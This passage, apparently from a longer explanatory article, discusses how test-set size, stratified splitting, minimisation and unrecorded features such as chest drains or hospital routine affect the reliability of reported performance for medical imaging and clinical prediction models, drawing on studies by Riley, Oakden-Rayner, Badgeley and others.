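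André and colleagues looked separately at the combinations whose coverage was far below the rest. With 50 test cases, all of these failures for accuracy came from imbalanced datasets, as did 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy. They recommend no single method for every setting, but the Wilson interval did best for accuracy on very small samples. With 10 cases its coverage was close to 95%, compared with 91% for the simplest bootstrap, and the difference stopped mattering at about 25 cases. Sensitivity is also a proportion, so the same advice should hold for a rare class's sensitivity.

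The simulations are limited because they use a distribution fitted to a model's outputs, which only approximates real patients. They also assume that the test cases are independent. Images of the same patient are correlated, and so, to a lesser degree, are patients from the same hospital. Intervals that ignore this correlation are usually too narrow.

### Eight cases of congenital heart disease

In *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, Abu Jassar, Almalkawi and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,252 chest X-rays of 3,415 patients from published case reports and trained several models to recognise 16 conditions. They put 30% of the data in the test set and kept each patient's images together. The test set had 214 images with pneumonia but only 22 with interstitial lung disease, 10 with bronchitis and 8 with congenital heart disease, so the intervals for these rarer conditions are wide.

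The reported 95% intervals for AUC were roughly 0.24 to 0.41 wide for these three rare conditions. DenseNet121, a widely used type of network, had an AUC of 0.66 for congenital heart disease, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.86. That range runs from slightly worse than random guessing to a respectable result. For pneumonia, the same network's interval was 0.64 to 0.72.

The network's accuracy for congenital heart disease was 99.6%, but a program that never reported the disease would have scored about 99.5%.

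Abu Jassar and colleagues advise readers to treat the rare-class figures, and any ranking of models by them, as indicative. They are more confident when they compare the test results with five-fold cross-validation on the training data. For congenital heart disease the two AUCs were 0.662 and 0.660, and they take such agreement to confirm that the split is representative. But with 8 positive images in the test set and 17 in the original training data, two estimates can easily be this close by chance, and their agreement does not narrow the interval.

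The intervals also assume that every label is correct. Software extracted the labels from the text of the case reports and agreed with a manual review of 500 reports 95% of the time. Only 3 of those 500 reports were positive for congenital heart disease, so the review is weak evidence of how accurate the labels are for that condition. If even one or two of the 8 test labels are wrong, the interval understates the uncertainty.

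### Comparing two models

Medical AI researchers often claim that a new model beats an older one. The difference is usually small, so testing such a claim takes more cases than estimating one model's accuracy.

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. Of these, 126 were about classification and 221 about segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour in an image). More than 80% of the papers claimed their method did best, but only 13% of the classification papers tested whether the lead was statistically significant. The median lead in accuracy was one percentage point. Among classification papers that used a separate test set, the median size was 500 images, and a quarter had 98 or fewer.

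For each paper, they estimated the probability that the top-ranked method was not really better than the runner-up, given the reported results. This probability depends on the size of the lead, the size of the test set and how often the two models are right about the same cases. Suppose a new model gets 450 of 500 images right and an old one gets 445. Both are right on 420 and both are wrong on 25, so the models differ on the other 55, of which the new model gets 30 right and the old one 25. Chance could easily produce a split of 30 to 25 between equally good models, and the probability that the new model is no better is about 25%. If a test of 4,000 images gave the same proportions, that probability would fall to about 3%.

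The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58%. The evidence in those 86% falls short of a common standard, but their claims may still be true. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that showing a lead of one percentage point takes a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images. The papers rarely reported how often their models agreed, so the researchers took typical values from a private dataset. Their conclusions held when they tried higher and lower values.

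These figures are for overall accuracy. The pneumonia classifier's lead of 1.3 points over an earlier model amounts to about five images in a test of 402. A claim that one model is better at recognising a rare disease would depend on far fewer images, since only the cases of that disease count.

### Sample sizes for models that predict risk

Many medical models give a probability, such as a 12% risk that a patient will deteriorate, and leave the decision to the doctor. A test of these models has to check the probabilities as well as the ranking of patients. The statistician Richard Riley and several co-authors created the most developed method for planning such a test. They designed it for external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from places, times or patients not used to train it.

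Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, set out the calculation for an outcome that either happens or does not. They call each patient with the outcome an "event". The researcher goes through these steps:

1. State what the target population will probably look like: the share of patients with the outcome, the model's likely AUC, and how its predicted risks will be spread. The original study of the model is a reasonable source.
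2. Choose how narrow the confidence interval should be for each of four measures.
3. Calculate the number of patients that each measure requires.
4. Take the largest of the four numbers.

Their example is a model that predicts which adults admitted to hospital with COVID-19 will need intensive care or breathing support, or will die. They expected at least one of these outcomes in 43% of patients.

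| Measure | What it tests | Target width | Patients needed | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | Whether the model predicts the right number of events overall | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | Whether high predictions are too high and low ones too low | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| AUC | Whether patients with the outcome get higher predictions | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardised net benefit | Whether acting on predictions above a 30% risk does more good than harm | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

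The study therefore needs at least 949 patients, the number required to estimate the calibration slope. Estimating only the AUC would require about a third as many.

The formula for the first measure shows what happens when an outcome is rare. If $\varphi$ is the share of patients with the outcome and SE is the standard error wanted for the logarithm of the ratio, then:

$$N=\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi\,\mathrm{SE}^2} \qquad\text{so}\qquad N\varphi=\frac{1-\varphi}{\mathrm{SE}^2}$$

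The number of events needed is $N\varphi$. For a rare outcome, $1-\varphi$ is close to 1, so making the outcome ten times rarer hardly changes the number of events needed but multiplies the number of patients by about ten. The same is roughly true for AUC. By the standard error formula that Riley's group uses, a confidence interval 0.1 wide around an AUC of 0.8 requires about 75 cases of a rare disease, plus a much larger number of patients without it.

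*Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same group, gives the sample size for testing a model that predicts mechanical heart valve failure, which was expected in 1.8% of patients. Precise estimates of calibration and AUC required at least 9,835 patients, of whom 177 would have a valve failure. The calibration slope again required the largest sample. Estimating the net benefit of acting on predicted risks above 8% required 6,443 patients, of whom 116 would have a valve failure.

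### Why a hundred events is not a rule

Before these calculations existed, researchers relied on a rule of thumb. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) resampled a large dataset to test six published models and concluded that a validation needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Other researchers reached similar figures, and the usual version of the rule also requires 100 patients without the outcome.

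Riley and colleagues call the rule a starting point but object that it doesn't account for the model or the setting. The spread of the predicted risks matters as well as the number of events. If a model gives nearly every patient a risk between 4% and 6%, it takes a great many patients to tell whether those at 6% have the event more often than those at 4%.

Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, used simulation to measure how the number of events affects precision. For a model that diagnoses blood clots in the deep veins, about 100 events gave a fairly precise AUC interval, 0.09 wide. The interval for the calibration slope, which is ideally 1, was 0.46 wide with the same number of events and 0.33 wide with 200. An AUC interval 0.1 wide required 85 events, while a slope interval 0.2 wide required 531 events among 2,430 patients. When the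 predicted risks were close together, the slope interval was more than 1 wide even with 500 events.

So 100 events may be plenty for one purpose and far too few for another, but researchers still use the rule. *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures* describes a validation on 140 patients enrolled between 2023 and 2025, of whom 90 had another fracture. The paper compares the 90 with the recommended 100 and concludes that the precision is sufficient for a robust assessment. But the usual rule also requires 100 patients without a new fracture, and the validation had only 50.

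Riley's method also has a weakness, because the researcher must assume the model's performance to plan a study that measures it. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, including Riley, replace the single assumed values with ranges of plausible ones in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025). A computer draws a prevalence, an AUC and a calibration from those ranges, simulates a validation study of a given size, and records the widths of the resulting intervals. After many repetitions, the researcher can see how often a study of that size would be precise enough.

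The original method aims for an interval of the right width on average, so an individual study may well miss it. The Bayesian version lets researchers set a stricter target, such as a 90% chance of achieving that width. Researchers can also apply the calculation to a subgroup, such as an ethnic minority, which then needs enough patients of its own.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues reworked the COVID-19 example and first applied the original method as a baseline. With the same target widths but slightly different assumptions about the patients, it required 1,056 patients instead of 949. A planned sample size is an estimate, so a team that aims for exactly the minimum risks having too few patients.

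### When the disease is too rare

A small sample is no more informative when the disease is rare. Two correct answers out of three give the same interval whether the disease affects one person in ten or one in a million. Doctors at a hospital that sees one case of a disease a year could reasonably object that if a test needs 100 cases, nobody will ever test a model on that disease, and patients who might have benefited will go without. They would be right about some diseases, for which no team will ever collect 100 cases.

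Much of the difficulty comes from taking patients as they arrive, because at a prevalence of 0.2%, finding 100 cancers takes about 50,000 patients on average. Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease, so a team can instead search archives for 100 cancers and add a smaller sample of other patients to measure specificity. Riley and colleagues also suggest combining data from several studies or from the records of many hospitals. Ten hospitals with ten cases each would together have 100.

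It is easier to show that a model is bad than that it is good with a small sample. If a model finds 2 of 10 cases, the Wilson interval runs from 6% to 51%, which rules it out for any use that requires finding most patients. If it finds all 10, the interval runs from 72% to 100%, so doctors still don't know whether it misses one patient in four or almost none. A team with only ten cases should still run the test, because it may prevent a serious mistake.

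How much precision a test needs depends on the decision it informs. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also calculate how much a larger study would improve the choice between using a model, treating everyone and treating no one. In their COVID-19 example, this approach required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. If a model is clearly better than the alternatives across the whole plausible range of its performance, a narrower range won't change what doctors do. The reduction in sample size is smaller when the interval for a dangerous disease is so wide that the model could be either useful or harmful.

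When nobody can add cases to a test set, a team can still use Riley and colleagues' formulas in reverse before running the test, to calculate how wide the intervals will be. If the set has only 3 cases of a disease and the model recognises 2 of them, the team should report "2 of 3, interval 21% to 94%", and the developers have no grounds for listing the disease among those the model can recognise.

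## What stratifying balances and what it leaves to chance

A stratified split makes the class proportions of the test set match those of the training data. It does not ensure that the test set has enough cases of each class or resembles the target population. A test set can have any one of these three properties without the others.

In the invented skin archive, a stratified split matches the class proportions exactly but leaves only 4 cancers in the test set, and their 2% share may be far from the natural prevalence. If the developers instead tested the model on 400 new cancers and 400 other images from the hospital that plans to use it, the class proportions would match neither the training data nor the target population. But the standard error of the sensitivity would be a tenth as large as with 4 cancers, and the test would use the hospital's own patients.

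Matching proportions is still useful, because a random split that puts too many cases of a class in the test set leaves too few for training. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives an example with 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species. A random test set of 50 contained 12, 22 and 16 flowers of the three species, leaving 38, 28 and 34 for training. According to the same guide, random splitting is usually not a major concern when a dataset is large and its classes are balanced.

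### How much precision stratifying adds

Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, compare two ways of choosing $n$ cases on which to measure a model's accuracy. One is to draw them at random. The other is to draw from each stratum in proportion to its size, as a stratified split does. If the strata are not tiny, the variances (the squares of the standard errors) are:

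$$V_{\text{random}}=\frac{A(1-A)}{n} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{stratified}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_k W_k A_k(1-A_k)$$

Here $A$ is the overall accuracy, $W_k$ is the share of cases in stratum $k$, and $A_k$ is the accuracy within it. When the strata are classes, $A_k$ is the sensitivity for class $k$. Subtracting one variance from the other gives the gain from stratifying:

$$V_{\text{random}}-V_{\text{stratified}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_k W_k(A_k-A)^2$$

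The gain in precision from stratifying depends on how much the model's accuracy differs between strata. If the model is equally accurate in all of them, there is no gain. Kumar and Raj conclude that proportional sampling will not usually reduce variance much.

Suppose a test set has 200 images, with 95% in a common class and 5% in a rare one. If the model's true sensitivity is 98% for the common class and 60% for the rare one, its overall accuracy is 96.1%.

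| | Random draw | Stratified draw |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases in the test | 10 on average | exactly 10 |
| Standard error of accuracy | 1.37 points | 1.24 points |
| Standard error of rare-class sensitivity | about 16 points | 15.5 points |

Stratifying helps the estimate of overall accuracy about as much as 45 extra images would. It does little for the rare class, because the test set still has about 10 cases of it. If the model finds 6 of the 10, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 31% to 83%.

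Kumar and Raj show that the variance of the accuracy estimate is lowest when each stratum gets cases in proportion to $W_k\sqrt{A_k(1-A_k)}$ rather than to its size. This gives more cases to strata where the model is often wrong. In this example, the rare class would get 31 of the 200 test cases instead of 10. The standard error would fall to 1.11 points for accuracy and 8.8 points for rare-class sensitivity, provided the developers weight the classes by their original shares when they calculate accuracy. The developers need to know roughly how accurate the model is in each stratum before they choose the cases, so Kumar and Raj suggest testing a few cases from each stratum first.

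An experiment with microscope images of tissue fits the formula well. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) trained four kinds of neural network on 400 images and tested them on 100, with two equally common classes. They repeated this on 100 random draws of the data, with and without stratifying. Stratifying made no detectable difference to the variance of the accuracy for three of the networks and halved it for the fourth.

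The fourth network had often learned almost nothing, and its average accuracy was 58%. A model that gives every image the same answer has a sensitivity of 100% for one class and 0% for the other, so its accuracy equals the first class's share of the test set. With 100 images drawn at random, that share has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Stratifying fixes that share at one half, so the useless model scores exactly 50% every time, which shows that a model with a steady score isn't necessarily good.

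Eve and colleagues still recommend stratifying every classification test. They call it "essentially free", and it did not detectably raise the variance in any of their runs. This advice is sensible as long as nobody treats a stratified split as evidence that the test set is large enough.

### Twenty positives among 120 cases

Baygin and colleagues compare single random splits with repeated stratified cross-validation on their invented dataset of 120 cases, 20 of them positive. The sensitivity figures are more informative than the steadier accuracy described earlier.

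| | 20 random splits, 18 test cases each | 20 repetitions of stratified five-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Positives tested each time | 3 on average | 20 |
| Average sensitivity | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| Lowest and highest | 25% and 100% | 50% and 65% |
| Standard deviation | 18.7 points | 4.3 points |

One of the random splits with the highest accuracy, 94.4%, had a single positive case in its test set. The model found it, so the measured sensitivity was 100%. In the split with five positive cases, the model found three and its accuracy was 77.8%. A developer who made only one split could have reported either result.

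The repeated stratified folds gave nearly the same average sensitivity with far less variation. Stratifying puts exactly 4 positives in each fold, so no fold's sensitivity depends on a single case. As with accuracy, this explains only part of the drop in variation.

But the standard deviation of 4.3 points measures only how much the results vary when the same 20 positives are divided differently. In a typical repetition the models found 12 of the 20, which has a Wilson interval of 39% to 78%. The share found could be very different in another 20 positive patients. Baygin and colleagues warn that stratification "cannot add positive cases" and that repetition creates "neither new patients nor representativeness".

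Repeating the split can still add precision. In the tissue experiment, Eve and colleagues found that, for the three networks that had learned the task, averaging over 20 stratified splits was as precise, on one measure of error, as using a single test set five to nine times as large. But this result concerns a training method's average performance over many training sets, and a hospital will use one particular model. More splits also cannot reduce the variance below a certain limit, because every split reuses the same patients, and that limit is high when a class has only 20 cases.

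### Why nobody can stratify on everything

Stratifying by class has almost no downside, but also stratifying by age, sex, camera and every other recorded variable can create more strata than there are cases of a rare class. Sex, age band and clinic, for example, made 30 strata for 20 skin cancers.

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US collaboration of radiology and medical physics organisations, collects medical images from many hospitals. It publishes about 80% of them and keeps about 20% back for testing algorithms. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how it divides patients between the two sets. The researchers' simulation used six variables: nine categories of age, seven of race, four of sex, three of ethnicity, three of COVID-19 status and four of image type. These combine into 9,072 strata for 5,000 patients.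 In practice MIDRC also stratifies by hospital, but the researchers left hospital out of the simulation because 5,000 patients is about what one hospital submits at a time.

They split the 5,000 patients 2,000 times with stratifying and 2,000 times at random. For each category, they compared the share of its patients in the public part with the expected 80%. Stratifying came closer to 80% for 24 of the 29 categories that had any patients, although the difference for one of the 24 was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

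It made no detectable difference for the other five groups: American Indian or Alaska Native patients (17), Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients (15), and patients with no recorded ethnicity (58), sex (3) or COVID-19 status (1).

Rounding explains these exceptions. If five patients share a stratum, the program can always put four in the public part and one in the part kept for testing. A stratum of one patient can't be divided 80:20, so the program assigns that patient at random, with a 20% chance of going to the test part. If each of the 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients is alone in a stratum, the program makes 17 separate random draws, as it would without stratifying. The number in the test part then averages 3.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If all 17 were in one stratum, the number would always be 3 or 4.

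Random rounding at least keeps the average right, which rounding to the nearest whole number would not.

How well stratifying balances a category depends on both its size and how its patients are spread over the strata. Stratifying helped with the 27 patients who had MRI scans but not with the 58 whose ethnicity was missing, probably because the 58 were scattered over more combinations of the other variables.

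Researchers who run clinical trials have long had the same problem when dividing patients into comparable treatment groups. Silcocks (2012), in *How many strata in an RCT?*, calculates that a trial of 250 patients should have no more than 13 strata to keep the risk of having fewer than ten patients in a stratum below 1%. *Allocation techniques for balance at baseline in cluster randomized trials*, a review of trials that assign whole groups such as clinics, describes simulations in which stratifying stopped working when the number of strata approached half the number of units to be assigned. It also cites advice to keep the number of strata below a quarter of the number of units.

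Most trials divide patients equally, but an 80:20 split needs larger strata, of at least five cancers each, so the 20 skin cancers can support at most four. Those could be the combinations of two sexes and two age bands, if the cancers happened to fall evenly among them. Kumar and Raj add that when strata are very small and the model is equally accurate in all of them, stratifying can make the accuracy estimate slightly less precise than random sampling would.

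### What minimisation could add

Clinical trials also use minimisation, which balances many variables without forming a stratum for every combination. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, describes how it works. The first patient goes to a random group. Each later patient goes to whichever group would leave the smallest total imbalance across the chosen variables, or has a high chance, such as 80%, of going there.

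A developer could divide a dataset in the same way, with a target of 20% of each category in the test set. Suppose the next patient is a woman over 65 from clinic C:

| | Patients so far, including her | Target in test | Already in test | If she joins the test | If she joins training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Over 65 | 30 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Clinic C | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
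| Total distance from targets | | | | 1 | 2 |

Putting her in the test set leaves a total imbalance of 1, and putting her in the training set leaves 2, so she goes to the test set. Minimisation needs enough patients in each category but not in each combination of categories, so it can handle ten variables, whereas strata that combined all ten would be nearly empty. Baughan and colleagues think minimisation might outperform their own method when patients are few relative to the number of strata. They did not test this, and they preferred stratifying because users can easily understand and modify it.

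Minimisation balances women, older patients and clinic C separately, so it could still put every older woman from clinic C in the training set. It was also designed mainly for groups of equal size. *Sequence balance minimisation* reports that with unequal groups the usual method can drift from the intended ratio, so a developer who wanted an 80:20 split would need an adapted version and should check the resulting sizes.

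Minimisation doesn't add patients either. With 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, the best it can do is put 3 or 4 of them in the test set. It also balances only the variables that somebody has chosen. *Use of randomisation in clinical trials*, a survey of UK practice, recommends it when there are many important factors, but only for factors known to affect the outcome.

### Features that nobody recorded

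In the skin archive, the unrecorded feature was a lack of dark pigment. If a quarter of all cancers of that kind lack it, the chance that all 4 test cancers have it is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. With 10 test cancers, the chance would still be nearly 6%. The developer could not tell from the results that the test set had no cancers without dark pigment.

Stratifying on a recorded variable can help if that variable goes along with the missing one. Ma and Liu (2023), in *Improving the Balance of Unobserved Covariates From Information Theory in Multi-Arm Randomization*, work out how much it helps in trials, including trials with groups of unequal size. Applied to a split, their result concerns $D$, the number of cases with the unrecorded feature in the test set minus the number expected from an exact proportional division. If the recorded strata are well balanced and the sample is large, the variance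 of $D$ is approximately:

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)\approx n\,\rho(1-\rho)\sum_s p_s\,q_s(1-q_s)$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases to divide and $\rho$ is the share that goes to the test set. Stratum $s$ contains a share $p_s$ of the cases, and a share $q_s$ of those have the unrecorded feature. If the feature is equally common in every stratum, stratifying on the recorded variable balances it no better than a random split of the same size. If each stratum contains only cases with the feature or only cases without it, the variance is zero and the split balances the feature perfectly.

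Most real variables fall in between, and the benefit is smaller than one might expect. Suppose the archive records skin type and half the cancers are in people with fair skin. The developer stratifies on skin type, so 2 of the 4 test cancers are from people with fair skin and the other 2 are from people with darker skin.

| Cancers without pigment, fair skin | Cancers without pigment, darker skin | Chance that the test has none |
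|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 32% |
| 40% | 10% | 29% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% |

Even when every cancer without pigment is in a person with fair skin, a quarter of the stratified test sets contain none of these cancers. For two yes-or-no features with correlation $r$, stratifying on one multiplies the standard deviation of $D$ for the other by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the standard deviation by only 13%, and even a correlation of 0.9 leaves 44% of it.

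Stratifying on a variable also helps balance unrecorded features that correlate with it, which is a reason to choose variables likely to correlate with many others, such as the hospital. Developers usually can't check how well this works, because measuring the correlation would require recording the unrecorded feature in at least some cases.

### The case for random assignment

A statistician could fairly object that this gives unrecorded features too much weight. Clinical trials depend on random assignment because nobody can list everything that affects a patient's recovery. The first advantage of random assignment that CONSORT lists is that it balances "both known and unknown prognostic factors". A stratified split also assigns cases at random within each stratum, so on average a feature nobody has thought of will be equally common in the training and test data.

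The objection extends to unrecorded features. If the dataset is a random sample of the target population, such a feature causes no systematic error in the measured sensitivity. Some test sets will have too many cancers without pigment and some too few, but these errors cancel out over repeated samples, and the ordinary standard error already allows for them. On this view, an unrecorded feature is one more source of chance variation, which a wide confidence interval correctly reflects.

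The balance holds on average over all possible splits, but a developer usually reports only one. If 5 of the archive's 20 cancers lack pigment, a stratified split puts the right proportion of them in the test set, which is one cancer, 47% of the time and puts none there 28% of the time. In the remaining 25% of splits, half or more of the test cancers lack pigment.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says that simple randomisation can usually be trusted to give roughly comparable groups in trials of several hundred participants or more. Smaller groups are less likely to be comparable, according to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*.

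A dataset of 10,000 images with 20 cancers is still a small sample for measuring sensitivity. A developer would need about 290 cancers in the test set to have a 95% chance that the share without pigment is within 5 percentage points of the true 25%.

The confidence interval also describes the class as a whole. An interval from 30% to 95% may well contain the model's true sensitivity for all cancers, but it does not estimate the sensitivity for cancers without pigment. A doctor treating a patient with such a cancer would want that estimate, and a test set with no such cases cannot provide it.

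A larger dataset would solve these problems of chance, but a trial and a model test also differ in a more basic way. A trial compares two treatments, so it needs two groups that resemble each other. If the trial enrolled unusually young patients, both groups are young, and the comparison is still fair for people like them. Random assignment doesn't show whether the result also holds for older patients.

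A model is tested to estimate how it will perform on future patients, so the test patients have to resemble those patients rather than the training patients. Suppose 5% of the cancers in the archive lack pigment, but 25% of those in the target population do. After a random split, about 5% of the cancers in each part will lack pigment, and with a million images the share will be almost exactly 5%. Any misleading feature that runs through the whole archive will be present in both parts. For the test set to resemble the target population, the archive itself would have to be a random sample of that population, and its patients are selected before anyone splits the data.

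MIDRC's researchers recognise this limit. Baughan and colleagues write that they do not aim to match the public data and the data kept for testing perfectly, and that MIDRC will sometimes change the demographic mix on purpose to check whether algorithms generalise. When someone submits an algorithm, MIDRC plans to test it on a sample that suits the medical task and the intended patients, rather than on all the data it has kept back.

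## How an unrecorded feature distorts the score

An unrecorded feature can make a test score misleading in two ways. It can mark a subgroup on which the model does worse, but which is too small to lower the average much. It can also be much more common in patients with the disease than in other patients, so the model learns to detect the feature instead of the disease. Researchers call a feature used this way a shortcut.

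If the model uses the feature as a shortcut, its score holds only where the feature and the disease occur together as often as they did in the archive. A stratified split does not reveal either problem, since both of its parts come from the same archive.

### Fractures that are hard to see

The term "hidden stratification" comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), which expands a 2019 preprint with the same X-ray results. The researchers used finer labels to divide the broad classes in medical datasets into subgroups, then measured how well a model did on each one.

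A model trained to find hip fractures in pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia had an AUC of 0.994. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, labelled the fractures by location and by how far the broken bone had moved.

| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 98.3% |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 100% |
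| Severely displaced | 228 | 99.6% |
| Cervical (in the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Pertrochanteric (lower down) | 319 | 99.7% |

The model missed about 2% of all fractures, but 10% of the subtle ones and 9% of the cervical ones. Doctors need little help with severely displaced fractures but are much more likely to overlook subtle ones, which the model also missed at the highest rate. Subtle fractures are only 6% of the total, so a model that missed all 38 of them and found every other fracture would still have a sensitivity of 94.1%.

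The size of the difference is uncertain. If the model found 34 of the 38 subtle fractures, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 76% to 96%. The weighted average of the four displacement groups is 98.8%, not 98.1%, so the table's figures can't all describe the same cases. The differences in sensitivity at the chosen threshold were statistically significant, but the differences in AUC were not.

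### Four causes of hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name four reasons why a model may do worse on a subgroup:

- Low prevalence: the training data contain few examples of it.
- Poor labels: more of its cases have the wrong class label.
- Subtle signs: the disease is harder to see.
- Spurious correlates: most of the class has a feature that goes along with the disease without being a sign of it, and the subgroup lacks that feature.

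They tested the first two on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 everyday photographs, because they could alter its contents. It has 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones, and they trained a network on the broad labels only. When they removed three quarters of the mountain photographs from the training data, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 71%, while accuracy on the broad class that includes mountains fell only from 87% to 82%. When they instead gave random labels to a quarter of the mountain photographs, accuracy fell to 73% on mountains and 82% on the broad class. A second subgroup, dolphins, showed the same pattern with smaller drops.

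MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays, is a medical example of poor labels. Radiologists had marked each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal" in their ordinary work. A later review found that they had marked 92% of fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of degenerative joint disease. A model trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative disease, which also has subtle signs. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this failure would rarely matter to patients, since degenerative disease is seldom urgent or unexpected.

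The same dataset shows that rarity alone need not cause a failure. Metal implants made up only 11% of the abnormal images, but they appear bright white on an X-ray, and the model's AUC for them was 0.98.

### Chest drains as a shortcut

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. ChestX-ray14, a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays, has labels for pneumothorax and 13 other conditions but none for drains.

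Oakden-Rayner reviewed the errors of a model trained on this dataset and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but after labelling the drains in the test set, the researchers found an AUC of 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one. The model's pneumothorax predictions were correct 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without.

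About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had chest drains. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and is being treated, so an alert from the model adds little. An alert is more useful for an untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal and which a doctor may not have noticed yet. The overall score therefore depended mainly on cases where the model was less useful.

Some of the gap may come from how hard some untreated cases are to detect, rather than from the shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small untreated pneumothoraces are so subtle that radiologists often miss them.

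A simple calculation shows how well a model could score by looking for drains alone. Let $d_+$ be the share of pneumothorax images with a drain and $d_-$ the share of other images with one. A model that answers "pneumothorax" whenever it detects a drain has a sensitivity of $d_+$ and a specificity of $1-d_-$, and its AUC is the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1+d_+-d_-}{2}$$

In a hypothetical archive, 10% of the images show a pneumothorax. A drain is present in 80% of those images and in 2% of the others. The drain detector would have an accuracy of 96.2% and an AUC of 0.89 on this archive, but it would miss every untreated pneumothorax. Stratifying by class would not fix this, because it leaves the share of images with a drain in each class ($d_+$ and $d_-$) the same on average in both parts of the split. A larger test set would only make the estimate of the misleading AUC more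 precise.

Less visible features, such as the scanner used, can act in the same way. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for software that grades prostate biopsies, describes patient groups that differed in cancer severity and whose biopsies were digitised on different scanners. A model could therefore learn to associate the look of a scanner's images with a grade. According to the protocol, results will be too optimistic if the validation data have the same bias, and the model will do poorly if they don't.

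### Hip fractures and hospital routine

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, checked for many possible shortcuts at once. They collected about 23,600 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture, from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. No patient had images in both the training and test sets, and the model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

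They then trained similar models to predict 19 other facts from the same X-rays: five about the patient, such as age and recent falls, and 14 about the hospital's procedures. All 19 models did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for which model of scanner was used and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as high priority. Most of these facts were associated with fractures, probably in part because hospitals handle patients differently when a doctor suspects one. A model that used only the hospital facts known when the X-ray was taken predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray did not improve the AUC.

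The researchers built new test sets to see whether the fracture model depended on such facts. Each set had the same 207 images with fractures and about as many without. In each successive set, they matched the images without fractures to the fracture images on more variables. The counts come from Badgeley and colleagues' 2018 preprint.

| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC | Fractures found | False alarms |
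|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 |

The model found about three quarters of the fractures in each test set, but its false alarm rate rose from 23% to 63%. In the last test set, the 95% interval for AUC was 0.46 to 0.58, so the model was no better than chance at telling patients with fractures from similar patients without them. Matching on age and sex had barely changed the AUC, so a developer who balanced the test set on those two variables alone would have missed the problem.

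Matching does not lower every model's score. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Adelaide hip-fracture model, its AUC was 0.99 on both random and matched images. This test was easier, because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on and those were more weakly linked to fracture. The Adelaide model also used sharper images and more carefully checked labels, and a separate network first zoomed in on the hip joint. The same model missed 10% of subtle fractures, so passing a test for shortcuts does not rule out poor performance on a subgroup.

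A model can have good reason to use patient information, since older people and people who have just fallen are more likely to have a fracture. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a program working without a doctor could benefit from inferring such facts. But a doctor already knows the patient's age and history, and may count the same evidence twice by treating the model's answer as independent. In a simulation, combining the image model's answer with the patient data as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on both.

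### Hospital signatures in pathology slides

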